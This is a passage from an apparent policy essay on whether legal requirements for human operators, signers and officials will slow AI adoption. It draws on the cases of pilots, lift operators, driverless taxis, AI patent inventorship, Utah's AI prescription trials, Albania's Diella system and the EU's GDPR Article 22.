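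Unions have jobs to protect, but the independent researchers found much the same weaknesses. Press reports differ on why EASA then paused its work on single-pilot operations. AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) links the pause to union opposition, and adds that Airbus would probably continue its research. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) notes that the agency's plan of January 2025 had already called for changes to the cockpit first. The second account seems more accurate, since the unions had always opposed the idea and the study's findings were new. In 2026, large airliners in Europe and the United States still need at least two pilots.

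Most of the study's objections concern missing technology, which general AI could supply as a machine that monitors the pilot and checks every decision. Proving that the machine is good enough would be harder. If a new kind of operation has had no fatal accident in n flights, we can say with 95 percent confidence only that its true rate is below about 3/n. To show directly that single-pilot airliners have fewer than one fatal accident per five million flights, airlines would need 15 million flights without one, and they cannot begin those flights until a regulator allows them. Two-person jets built up their safety record while larger aircraft still carried crews of three. Single-pilot freight flights might similarly provide a record for single-pilot airliners.

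### The lift operator

Early passenger lifts needed an operator to work the doors and stop the car level with the floor. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, looked at the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census. By 2010 only one of them, lift operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation, according to Time's *What History Says About the Risk of AI Automating Jobs Away*.

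In the popular account, passengers' fear kept lift operators in place for half a century. Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, dates the driverless lift to 1900 and quotes the historian Lee Gray, who says early passengers walked in, saw no operator and walked straight out. Automatic lifts became common only after 1950.

Gray's own articles suggest that technology explains much of the delay. Push-button lifts went into private houses and small apartment buildings from the 1890s, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. They were slow, answered one call at a time and left passengers to open and close the doors. In 1925 engineers at the manufacturer Otis designed a system that collected everyone travelling in the same direction, but Gray (2023) reports that busy buildings typically did not use the version without an operator.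 The first new office building with self-service lifts opened in Dallas around 1950, according to the Southeastern Architectural Archive (2011). That May an Otis construction supervisor still called lifts without operators "not practical" for busy offices, in a patent application quoted in Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*. He proposed moving the operator to a control desk with a television screen. So some apartment houses kept operators for decades after the technology was adequate, but busy office buildings kept them for only a few years.

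The strike of September 1945 gave building owners a reason to want the new machines. New York's lift operators walked out, and Henn reports that one and a half million office workers could not get to work and that the city lost 100 million dollars in taxes. Both sides had accepted arbitration by the fifth day, according to the Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945). Parziale (2021) treats the strike as a show of solidarity, since other workers respected the picket lines. That solidarity gave the operators power, but it also showed owners how much they depended on the operators.

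The strike was not the only reason lift operators lost their jobs. New York still had 35,000 operators in 1950 and 10,000 by 1963, according to Realtime 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963). The Empire State Building was then about to spend 2 million dollars on 58 automatic lifts. Its managers expected to recover the money within five years by dismissing 65 operators, which implies a saving of at least 6,000 dollars per operator each year. Savings on that scale would have given most landlords a reason to automate even without a strike.

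Henn credits three things with changing passengers' minds: advertisements in which children and grandmothers rode alone, a recorded voice that told people what to do, and a red stop button. No one tested these against each other, or against passengers simply getting used to the lift. Office workers also had little choice, since the landlord bought the lift and the alternative was the stairs. In 1963 some young women in New York still would not enter an empty car and waited for other passengers because they feared crime. A Chicago operators' union had raised the same concern in a 1953 campaign reproduced by Pessimists Archive. Some buildings responded by installing cameras that the doorman watched.

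### Taxis without drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began testing cars with nobody at the wheel near Phoenix in 2017 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public there in October 2020. In China, Baidu began charging for driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022. California allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour in August 2023.

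That October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her about twenty feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding information. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxi service a year later. Waymo kept its permits and expanded, since the state had reimposed the human operator requirement on Cruise without banning the technology.

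In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. It still employs people to advise cars that run into difficulty, and it told a US senator that month that about 70 of them were on duty at any time, or roughly one for every 40 cars in its fleet of about 3,000. This is similar to what the Otis supervisor had proposed for lifts, except that Waymo's remote staff step in only when a car requests help.

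The safety evidence is good, though much of it comes from Waymo. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company published a comparison of 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with human driving on similar roads. The cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 92 percent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. Outsiders can check part of this evidence because companies must report serious crashes to the federal government.

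Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion about whether driverless cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. About 1.2 people die in crashes for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so one or two deaths would be expected over the 127 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven by September 2025. By the same rule of 3/n, the cars would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show a lower rate. Driverless cars also make mistakes that few careful people would make. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars had driven past school buses stopped for children.

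Some governments still require a human operator in self-driving vehicles, or have considered requiring one. New York State requires a human behind the wheel even in tests. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow commercial driverless services outside New York City, but withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature. Boston councillors proposed in 2025 that every self-driving car in the city carry a human safety operator. California's legislature voted in 2023 and again in 2024 to require one in heavy self-driving trucks. The Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, strongly backed both bills, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them. These rules and proposals differ from the rule on airline pilots because there was already a large public record of cars driving without anyone at the wheel.

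### What customers say and what they do

Experiments confirm that people often prefer human work, but how strongly depends on what they are buying. Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni reported in 2021 that customers preferred human to robotic labour more strongly for products they use to express something about themselves. The researchers traced this to a wish for uniqueness, which people associate with human work. Passengers express little about themselves through a taxi ride, so on this account a taxi driver should be easier to replace than a jeweller.

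In earlier experiments, published in 2019, the same three researchers asked people about workers losing their jobs. Most preferred that other workers be replaced by people rather than robots. When they imagined losing their own job, more of them preferred to be replaced by a robot, because its success was less of a judgement on them. Someone might therefore vote to protect taxi drivers' jobs and still use driverless taxis.

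Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make mistakes. They later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its answers, even slightly. The lift's stop button may reassure passengers in the same way, even though they almost never press it.

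Most such experiments involve unfamiliar machines or brief encounters, and surveys have the same weakness. In early 2025 the American Automobile Association found that 61 percent of US drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car and only 13 percent would trust one. That spring the price-comparison company Obi found that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost 20.43 dollars, against 15.58 for Uber and 14.44 for Lyft. Waymo still had plenty of customers willing to pay more for a ride without a driver, though some were surely paying for novelty, a newer car or not having to tip.

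The survey and the fares are compatible because 13 percent of American drivers is about 30 million people, far more than a few thousand cars can carry. A company can start with the willing minority while others watch. Support for driverless taxis among San Francisco voters rose from 44 to 67 percent between 2023 and 2025 in polls by the local political group GrowSF. Starting with a willing minority is harder for an airline, because a hundred and fifty people share each flight and most of them have to accept the crew.

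Some demand for human work will last, but readers of the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee have disagreed about how much. One pointed out that people already buy handmade pottery even though machines make better pottery for less. Another replied that such goods are a very small part of the economy. The taxi evidence supports the second reader on transport, but it has little bearing on therapists or nurseries.

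### Why some operators go and others stay

A human operator costs some customers far more than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a taxi driver costs 25 dollars an hour and completes two trips an hour, which adds 12.50 dollars to each trip. A second pilot who costs 250 dollars an hour, on an aircraft with 150 passengers, adds about 1.70 dollars per passenger for each hour in the air. If the Baumol effect raised both wages tenfold, the driver would add 125 dollars to each trip and the pilot about 17 dollars per passenger for each hour.

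| Operator | Cost to each customer | Safety record without the operator | Who decides | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight engineer | Low | About fifteen years of two-person jets before 1981 | Regulators, airlines and unions | Absent from new airliners |
| Second pilot | Low | None on large airliners | Regulators | Still required |
| Lift operator | Low per ride, high for the landlord | Decades in small buildings | Landlords | Almost gone |
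| Taxi driver | High | More than 100 million miles | Riders, where the law allows | Going in some cities, required in others |

Cost alone is a poor predictor of whether a human operator will be kept, since flight engineers cost little per passenger and were still removed from the cockpit. A record of safe operation without that person seems to matter more. Such a record settled the argument about the flight engineer, and the lack of one is the main obstacle to removing the second pilot. Airlines take much longer than taxis to build this record. Minor crashes on city streets are common enough for a few thousand driverless taxis to produce useful statistics within months, while fatal airline accidents are so rare that the whole industry needs years to do so.

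Organised workers can delay a change, but they rarely stop it for good. The pilots' unions kept a third person in the cockpit of some 737s for more than a decade after the FAA stopped requiring one. The lift operators' strike probably sped up their replacement, because it made relying on them look expensive. Unions have done best where a law already requires a person, as in New York, since they then only have to block a vote to change it.

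People tend to become comfortable with a change after it happens. Pilots trusted the crew size they knew, and passengers got used to automatic lifts by riding in them. Where the law allows companies to offer a machine, surveys taken before people have tried it therefore overstate how long their preference will keep a human operator necessary. A legal ban stops people from getting that experience, so it can prolong the reluctance that justifies the ban.

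These cases support the view that human requirements will give way, though the second pilot's job has survived, partly because it costs passengers so little. For the same reason, it hardly holds back the economy. An aircraft flies no more slowly with two pilots, and the other operators didn't hold up the work around them either, except when the lifts stopped in 1945.

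## Patents, prescriptions and the required human signature

The law requires inventors and prescribers to be human, but they may only have to put their name on a document, whereas a pilot has to be on board for the whole flight. How much this rule slows innovation depends on what the person must do before signing and whether anyone makes sure they do it.

### The DABUS applications

In July 2019 Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for two US patents, one for a "neural flame" and one for a "fractal container". He named his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor of both and maintained that he had contributed nothing to the ideas. He also filed a document assigning the machine's rights to himself. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) rejected the applications as incomplete because they named no human inventor.

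Thaler sued and lost in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), decided by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases. The court relied mainly on the Patent Act's definition of an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered something. In American statutes, "individual" means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise. The Act also uses "himself" and "herself" for inventors but never "itself", and it requires them to swear that they believe they are the original inventor. Thaler argued that patents for AI inventions would encourage innovation, but the judges called this speculative and said that no policy argument could override unambiguous text. They declined to discuss the nature of invention. The requirement that an inventor be human therefore comes from the statute, and Congress could end it by changing the definition.

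The UK Supreme Court unanimously reached the same result in December 2023. Thaler had also argued that owning DABUS entitled him to its inventions, much as the owner of a cow owns her calf, but the court rejected this. It added that the case might well have ended differently if he had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool. South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS as the inventor, but its patent office doesn't examine whether an invention meets the requirements for a patent.

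### What a named inventor must contribute

Most companies would happily name a person as the inventor, so they mainly need to know how much that person must have done. In February 2024 the USPTO told its examiners to use the test that courts apply to joint inventors, which requires each person to have contributed significantly to the invention. A person could meet it by designing a prompt to draw out a particular solution or by building substantially on the AI system's answer, but not just by giving the system a problem to solve.

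The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew that approach in November 2025. The test for joint inventors now applies only when several people were involved. Someone who worked alone with AI must meet the traditional standard of conception by having in mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The idea must be clear enough that a person of ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research. AI systems may "generate ideas" but count as tools, like laboratory equipment. The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) point out that both versions rest on the same court decisions. They see the change as one of emphasis, with examiners told to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents.

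Suppose an AI system designs the kidney medicine, and a chemist then studies the molecule, works out why it should help and describes how to make it. She has the complete invention in mind, but she got it from the machine. Someone who learns of an invention from another person is not its inventor. The guidance does not make clear whether the same applies to someone who learns of it from a tool. She would have a better claim to be the inventor if she had chosen the biological target, set the properties the molecule needed and picked it from a list of candidates.

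The patent office presumes that the named inventors are the real ones and will rarely question them, though it tells examiners to reject any application that names a machine as an inventor. The risk comes later, when a competitor who wants to sell the medicine argues in court that the patent names the wrong person. A deliberately false oath is also a crime. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) therefore stresses the need to document what the humans contributed.

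If an honest contribution took forty hours per medicine, inventors would need 40,000 hours for a thousand AI-designed medicines, about as much time as two thousand volunteers would give to the trial of one. This would add little delay, since the patent office usually takes around two years to decide on an application. The rule could do more harm if AI became so independent that nobody could honestly take the inventor's oath. A company could still sell the medicine without a patent, but it would lose much of the exclusivity that pays for trials. US law separately keeps generic copies of most new drugs off the market for about five years, which may be too short to recover the cost.

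### Why a prescription needs a prescriber

In 1951 Congress required a licensed practitioner's prescription for drugs too dangerous to use unsupervised. The prescriber is supposed to judge whether the drug suits the patient now, and can lose their licence for carelessness. Renewals need this judgment too, according to Alan Smith, a family doctor who heads Utah's medical licensing board. He says in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their condition has changed. A blood thinner that was safe at the last visit can be dangerous if the patient has since developed a stomach ulcer.

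Prescribing is one of many tasks that require a licence. According to a 2015 White House report, state licensing covered less than 5 percent of American workers in the early 1950s and about a quarter by 2008. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the think tank CEPA, expects such rules to keep people in many tasks that AI could do, because attempts at reform will meet resistance. But states have loosened some of these rules, and Utah now lets nurse practitioners, physician assistants, psychologists and pharmacists prescribe.

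The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would also let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. Perrone reports that in July 2026 state and federal laws still limited prescribing to licensed professionals, and the FDA had not authorised any AI chatbot. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI. The institute's health policy director attributes the opposition mainly to health workers' fears for their incomes. That may be part of it, but Smith's point about ulcers holds whether or not his income is at stake.

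### Utah's trial of AI renewals

In 2024 Utah created an office that can temporarily waive rules for AI companies, which let the state try AI prescription renewals without a new licensing law. It announced a trial with the company Doctronic in January 2026. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the company's AI renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle, and the system checks the prescription against a national database. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point. Each renewal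 cost four dollars at launch, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review).

Utah went further in October 2026, when it let the company Nolla use AI to write first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes a schedule for reducing doctors' review much like Doctronic's.

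| Doctors' review | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, acne treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Every prescription, before it reaches the pharmacy | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| A monthly sample | 5 to 10 percent | At least 10 percent |

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the fact, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the trial. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), on the grounds that a doctor was still approving every renewal. Doctors were still doing so after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

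In the state's published results for the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two accepted the renewal 97 percent of the time. When the AI declined to renew, doctors thought it too cautious in 31 percent of cases. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the licensing board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

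These results are encouraging but weak. The sample was small, and the doctors worked for Doctronic and reviewed decisions the machine had already made. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. By the rule of 3/n, the absence of serious incidents among 250 patients shows only that serious harm affects fewer than about one in eighty. The state has since ordered an independent evaluation.

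Doctors' resistance has changed the trials more than it has slowed them. Utah dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list. Nolla met the licensing board before launching, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee its reviews. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's experiment. The state has about forty more proposals to consider, and one of its long-term ideas is to license AI much as it licenses doctors, after training and a supervised "digital residency".

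### New requirements for a human

Other lawmakers have been adding human requirements. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork, but they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts before using it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. In September 2026 California banned employers from firing people based on an AI decision alone. Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on automated management decisions in October 2025.

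The two laws would affect growth very differently. A manager who must consider each dismissal spends perhaps an hour on it, which is trivial compared with the cost of replacing a worker. In Illinois, a person must conduct the therapy itself, so the number of therapists limits the supply, and the price will rise because of the Baumol effect. But the law doesn't stop residents from telling a general chatbot about their troubles, and many will if a therapist is expensive or has a long waiting list. Much of the demand may then move to chatbots even if the requirement stays in force.

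Lawmakers passed such laws because AI had become good enough for companies to use it in these roles. This suggests that human requirements don't always erode as machines improve, though it is too early to know how long the laws will last.

### Signing without checking

A signature shows who takes responsibility for a decision. Verifying whether the decision is right can take thousands of times as long as signing. Utah has separated the two in law through its agreement with Doctronic, which protects clinicians from discipline when their only part in a renewal is to be the "named prescriber". Nolla's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that each of the company's prescriptions will also carry a clinician's name, although no person writes the prescription.

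Signing without checking is much older than these trials. In 2010 an employee of the American mortgage lender GMAC admitted that he had been signing about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month without verifying their contents. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims flagged by software over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 rejections would take about 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account and said the system sped up payment for routine tests.

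| Time spent on each case | Cases one doctor can clear in eight hours |
|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 24,000 |
| 2 minutes | 240 |
| 15 minutes | 32 |

Even reviewers who look can defer to the machine. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists assessed 82 percent of the images correctly when the suggestions were correct, but only 46 percent when they were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 80 percent to 20 percent. A high rate of agreement, like the 91 percent in Utah, can therefore mean that the machine is good or that the reviewer trusts it too much. Regulators could tell the difference by adding known mistakes to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports test their baggage screeners this way, with false images of weapons.

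A clinician's signature may be useful even if the clinician checked nothing, because it gives an injured patient someone to sue. But a company can take on that role. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for its AI, though it isn't settled how the law will treat such companies. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford University, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have yet to decide whether they are liable as a doctor would be. If courts decide they are, there will be little reason left to require the clinician's signature.

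### Whether machines can do the checking

If the law or the risk of error demands real verification, the human requirement could slow growth a great deal. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human verification will become the economy's scarce input. More computing power keeps making it cheaper to automate a task, but checking the result still takes human time and experience. They note that AI first became popular for chat, pictures and short pieces of code, which a user can check in seconds, while longer and riskier work is harder to check. They also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink, because AI takes over the junior work that turns people into experts.

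This would be a far larger weak link than the consent of trial participants. But Catalini and colleagues fear that firms will release unchecked work, because they keep the profit while others bear much of the risk. Measured output could then grow explosively while containing many hidden faults. On their account, scarce verification limits how much of the growth is valuable, but it limits measured growth only where a law, an insurer or a wary customer requires the check.

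One alternative to human review is to have machines check AI's work. In mathematics, a simple program can already confirm every step of a formal proof, however clever the system that wrote it. Software tests can check code in a similar way, though they miss errors their author didn't think to test for. Doctronic uses a language model to review all its conversations with patients. Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because AI systems share blind spots. Elliot Kim and colleagues found evidence of this in 2025 when they compared hundreds of language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

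Suppose a checker misses one mistake in ten. Adding a second, equally accurate checker with unrelated weaknesses would leave one mistake in a hundred. If the second checker instead missed six in ten of the mistakes the first had missed, six in a hundred would remain, which is still fewer than the ten left by the first checker alone. Human checkers share blind spots too, and the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment missed far more than one in ten of the machine's mistakes. The case for human verification depends on evidence that people catch what machines miss, and that evidence is thin for routine work.

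People also don't have to check everything. If doctors examine 300 renewals chosen at random and find no serious mistakes, the rule of 3/n puts the rate of serious mistakes below about one in a hundred, whether the system has handled ten thousand renewals or ten million. AI can also help decide which cases need more human attention. In a Swedish trial with 80,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. The radiologists did 44 percent less reading and found at least as many cancers.

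Catalini and colleagues probably overstate how scarce human verification will be for work that repeats. Their argument is stronger for decisions that are rare, new or very harmful to get wrong, because a sample of past cases is a poor guide to the next one. Decisions about new medicines are of this kind, but the shortage there is of trial evidence, not human reviewers.

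## Whether public decisions need human officials

A public official's decision binds even people who opposed it, whereas a patient who distrusts one doctor can usually find another. People bound by a public decision may therefore care who made it, even when it is correct. In September 2025 Albania seemed to hand such decisions to a machine when its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and manage and award all public tenders, as Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reported. He promised that tenders would become completely free of corruption, which has long been an obstacle to Albania's joining the European Union.

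### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services. AKSHI, the national information technology agency, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

The legal documents gave Diella far less power than the announcement suggested. The president's list of ministers left Diella out, and his decrees made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Rama said he was delegating only fast data processing, not final decisions. In El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026), the opposition asks whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped someone commit fraud. The decrees did not establish who would be held responsible in individual tenders, and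 ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) notes that the government never named a person who would be legally responsible for Diella's decisions.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees. In October 2026 the court dismissed the request by a majority. It held that the decrees addressed only the prime minister and set no general rule it could review, and that the members had no standing to bring a dispute over constitutional powers. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out that the court therefore did not rule on whether the appointment was constitutional.

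The court described Diella as a platform without legal personality, which nobody had appointed to the cabinet. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that, in the court's view, technology cannot create, transfer or replace a public power, and responsibility always stays with the official or body to which the law gives that power. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026), two judges dissented, arguing that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility.

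A year after the announcement, Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. The head of the procurement agency said the project was in development and its technical specifications were barely finished, ABC Color reports. Prosecutors were investigating senior people at AKSHI for allegedly rigging tenders, though nothing suggests that anyone used Diella to do it. In November 2026, Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, and promised that losing bidders could check every page of a tender by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. According to MIA's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* (2026), the economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of 2027.

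Albania's government was eager to advertise a machine minister but left the legal power with people, so the country has not yet tested whether people would accept a machine's decisions.

### Why a correct decision might not be enough

The philosopher John Danaher gave the best-known argument against machine rule in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He adapted it from David Estlund's argument against rule by experts. Estlund's reply to an expert who knows better is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some people know better than others which policies are right, but denies that this gives them authority over everyone else.

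Danaher argues that legitimate public decisions require a procedure that people can understand and take part in, and that reliance on algorithms reduces both understanding and participation. He concludes that such reliance threatens legitimacy, however good the results are. He is more concerned here with systems whose reasoning is too complex for people to follow than with secret data collection. A builder who loses a tender on price knows why she lost. If a system compared the bids on a thousand indicators, neither she nor a journalist could follow its reasoning well enough to dispute the result.

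He considers two responses and expects neither to succeed without sacrificing other things we value. A society could resist by keeping algorithms out of public decisions, but it would lose any benefits they bring. It could instead accommodate them by adding human reviewers or improving people's abilities, but the reviewers would also struggle to follow the algorithms' reasoning.

The premise about understanding rules out opaque systems, even when a human is in charge, but permits a machine that applies published rules and gives reasons people can check. France's Constitutional Council made a similar distinction in 2018, when it allowed officials to automate some administrative decisions but not to rely solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the officials' control. Participation is harder to provide. A machine can read a bidder's evidence, but citizens need a vote or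 a representative to have a say in what tenders should reward.

Another argument for human officials is that they can be held accountable. An official can be made to explain a decision, and can lose her job or go to prison for it. A machine can produce an explanation, but punishing it would achieve nothing. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's "Robodebt" scheme used an automated calculation to claim welfare debts, and wrongly recovered about 750 million Australian dollars from some 380,000 people. A royal commission later questioned the ministers and officials behind the scheme, and could hold them responsible although they had not examined the individual debts. Accountability therefore requires somebody to answer for the system, which takes far less human work than deciding every case.

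The argument from self-government starts from the idea that citizens in a democracy are supposed to make the rules they live under. If a machine set taxes exactly as the voters would have, they would get the taxes they wanted but would not have chosen them, just as a volunteer has not consented if a predictor answers for her. This is the best argument for calling a human decision a constitutive requirement.

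The argument from self-government applies much more strongly to voters and the parliament they elect than to a procurement officer, whom voters did not choose any more than they would choose a machine. Citizens who let a machine apply their tender rules still govern themselves if they can change the rules and switch off the machine. They would lose that control if, after some decades, nobody understood procurement well enough to take over the work again.

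### The case against requiring a human

*A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by the University of Chicago law professor Aziz Huq, finds no general justification for such a right. Huq considers whether people decide more accurately, give those affected a better chance to be heard and to receive reasons, or treat them more as individuals, and whether machine decisions harm others. None of these grounds supports a human decision in every case. Human officials also make mistakes, rely on generalisations about groups and give reasons that hide their real motives. Huq would instead give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", and would use that right to address discrimination and unfair procedure.

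Legislatures have also long let formulas settle important matters. Since 1941 American law has used a fixed formula to divide House of Representatives seats among the states. After the 2020 census New York lost a seat that it would have kept with 89 more residents, and no official considered whether that was fair. American public pensions have risen automatically with prices since 1975. Since 2017 German law has allowed fully automated administrative decisions where a specific law permits them and an official would have no discretion.

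Anyone can recalculate the result of such a formula, whereas a legislature that relied on advanced AI could not know beforehand what the AI would decide. But legislatures already delegate to agencies without knowing what the agencies will decide. The US Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set limits for common air pollutants that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and let the agency choose the numbers. Congress can question the agency's head and cut its budget, and it could do the same to the people who run an AI system.

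Some philosophers would go further. Richard Arneson argues that a political system is justified by its results, so democracy deserves support only if it produces better results than the alternatives. Procurement gives this view some support. Rama has called Albania "a country of cousins", and a firm that loses a contract to an official's cousin has no reason to accept the decision as binding, even though a human made it.

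Accuracy is a good reason to trust a machine when people agree on what a correct answer would be, such as the cheapest bid that meets the specification, but it is a much weaker reason when they disagree about what to value. If a town must choose between a factory's jobs and the wetland the factory would destroy, better predictions would help residents understand what they would gain and lose, but they would still have to choose. The argument for human authority is strongest for choices like this. Most product approvals involve at least one, because somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable for a given benefit.

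### Article 22 and the SCHUFA case

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organisations may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

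A decision may still count as "solely" automated if an employee approves whatever the machine recommends. European data protection authorities advised that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union then closed a related gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. SCHUFA had given a lender a woman's score, and the lender then refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave only a general description, citing trade secrets, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

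The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the loan applicant would have had little protection, because SCHUFA, which had the information, would not have counted as making a decision, and the lender did not have the information to give her. The court left it to German judges to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring. The judgment means that a human who nearly always follows a score does not take the decision outside Article 22.

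The legal requirement for human involvement has wide exceptions, and lawmakers can widen them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies automate a decision needed for a contract even where a human could have made it. Human review on request also takes little labour. If a system made a million decisions a year, people objected to two percent of them and each review took half an hour, they would take 10,000 hours in total, or about five full-time jobs.

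Article 22 would hardly affect the approval of new products, because it protects individuals from automated decisions about themselves. It would not stop a regulator from letting a machine approve the kidney medicine, though other laws might.

### Experiments on perceived legitimacy

In an online experiment published in 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich tested how people react to automated political decisions. They randomly assigned 572 people to consider EU decisions made by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by politicians and AI together. Participants rated how much citizens could influence the decisions, how good the process was and how good the results would be.

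| Who decides | Citizens' influence | Process | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians alone | Rated highest | No difference from the mixed version | No difference from the mixed version |
| Politicians with AI | Lower than politicians alone | No difference from politicians alone | No difference from politicians alone |
| AI alone | Seen as illegitimate | Seen as illegitimate | Seen as illegitimate |

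With about 190 people in each group, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, usually considered small to moderate. People may therefore rate mixed decisions slightly lower on process and results without the experiment detecting it. The objection to AI alone was clearer, but participants were judging a description of something they had never experienced, as were drivers who told pollsters they feared self-driving cars.

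People are more accepting of AI when they judge particular decisions. Theo Araujo and colleagues (2020) gave scenarios from the media, health care and the courts to 958 people in the Netherlands, who often rated AI decisions as highly as those of human experts, or higher. In two experiments on court cases, Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022) found that people thought human judges were fairer than AI judges. The gap shrank when the AI held a hearing and gave a decision people could interpret. People preferred human judges more because they believed them to be accurate and thorough than because they were concerned about dignity, so the preference might fade if machines proved more accurate.

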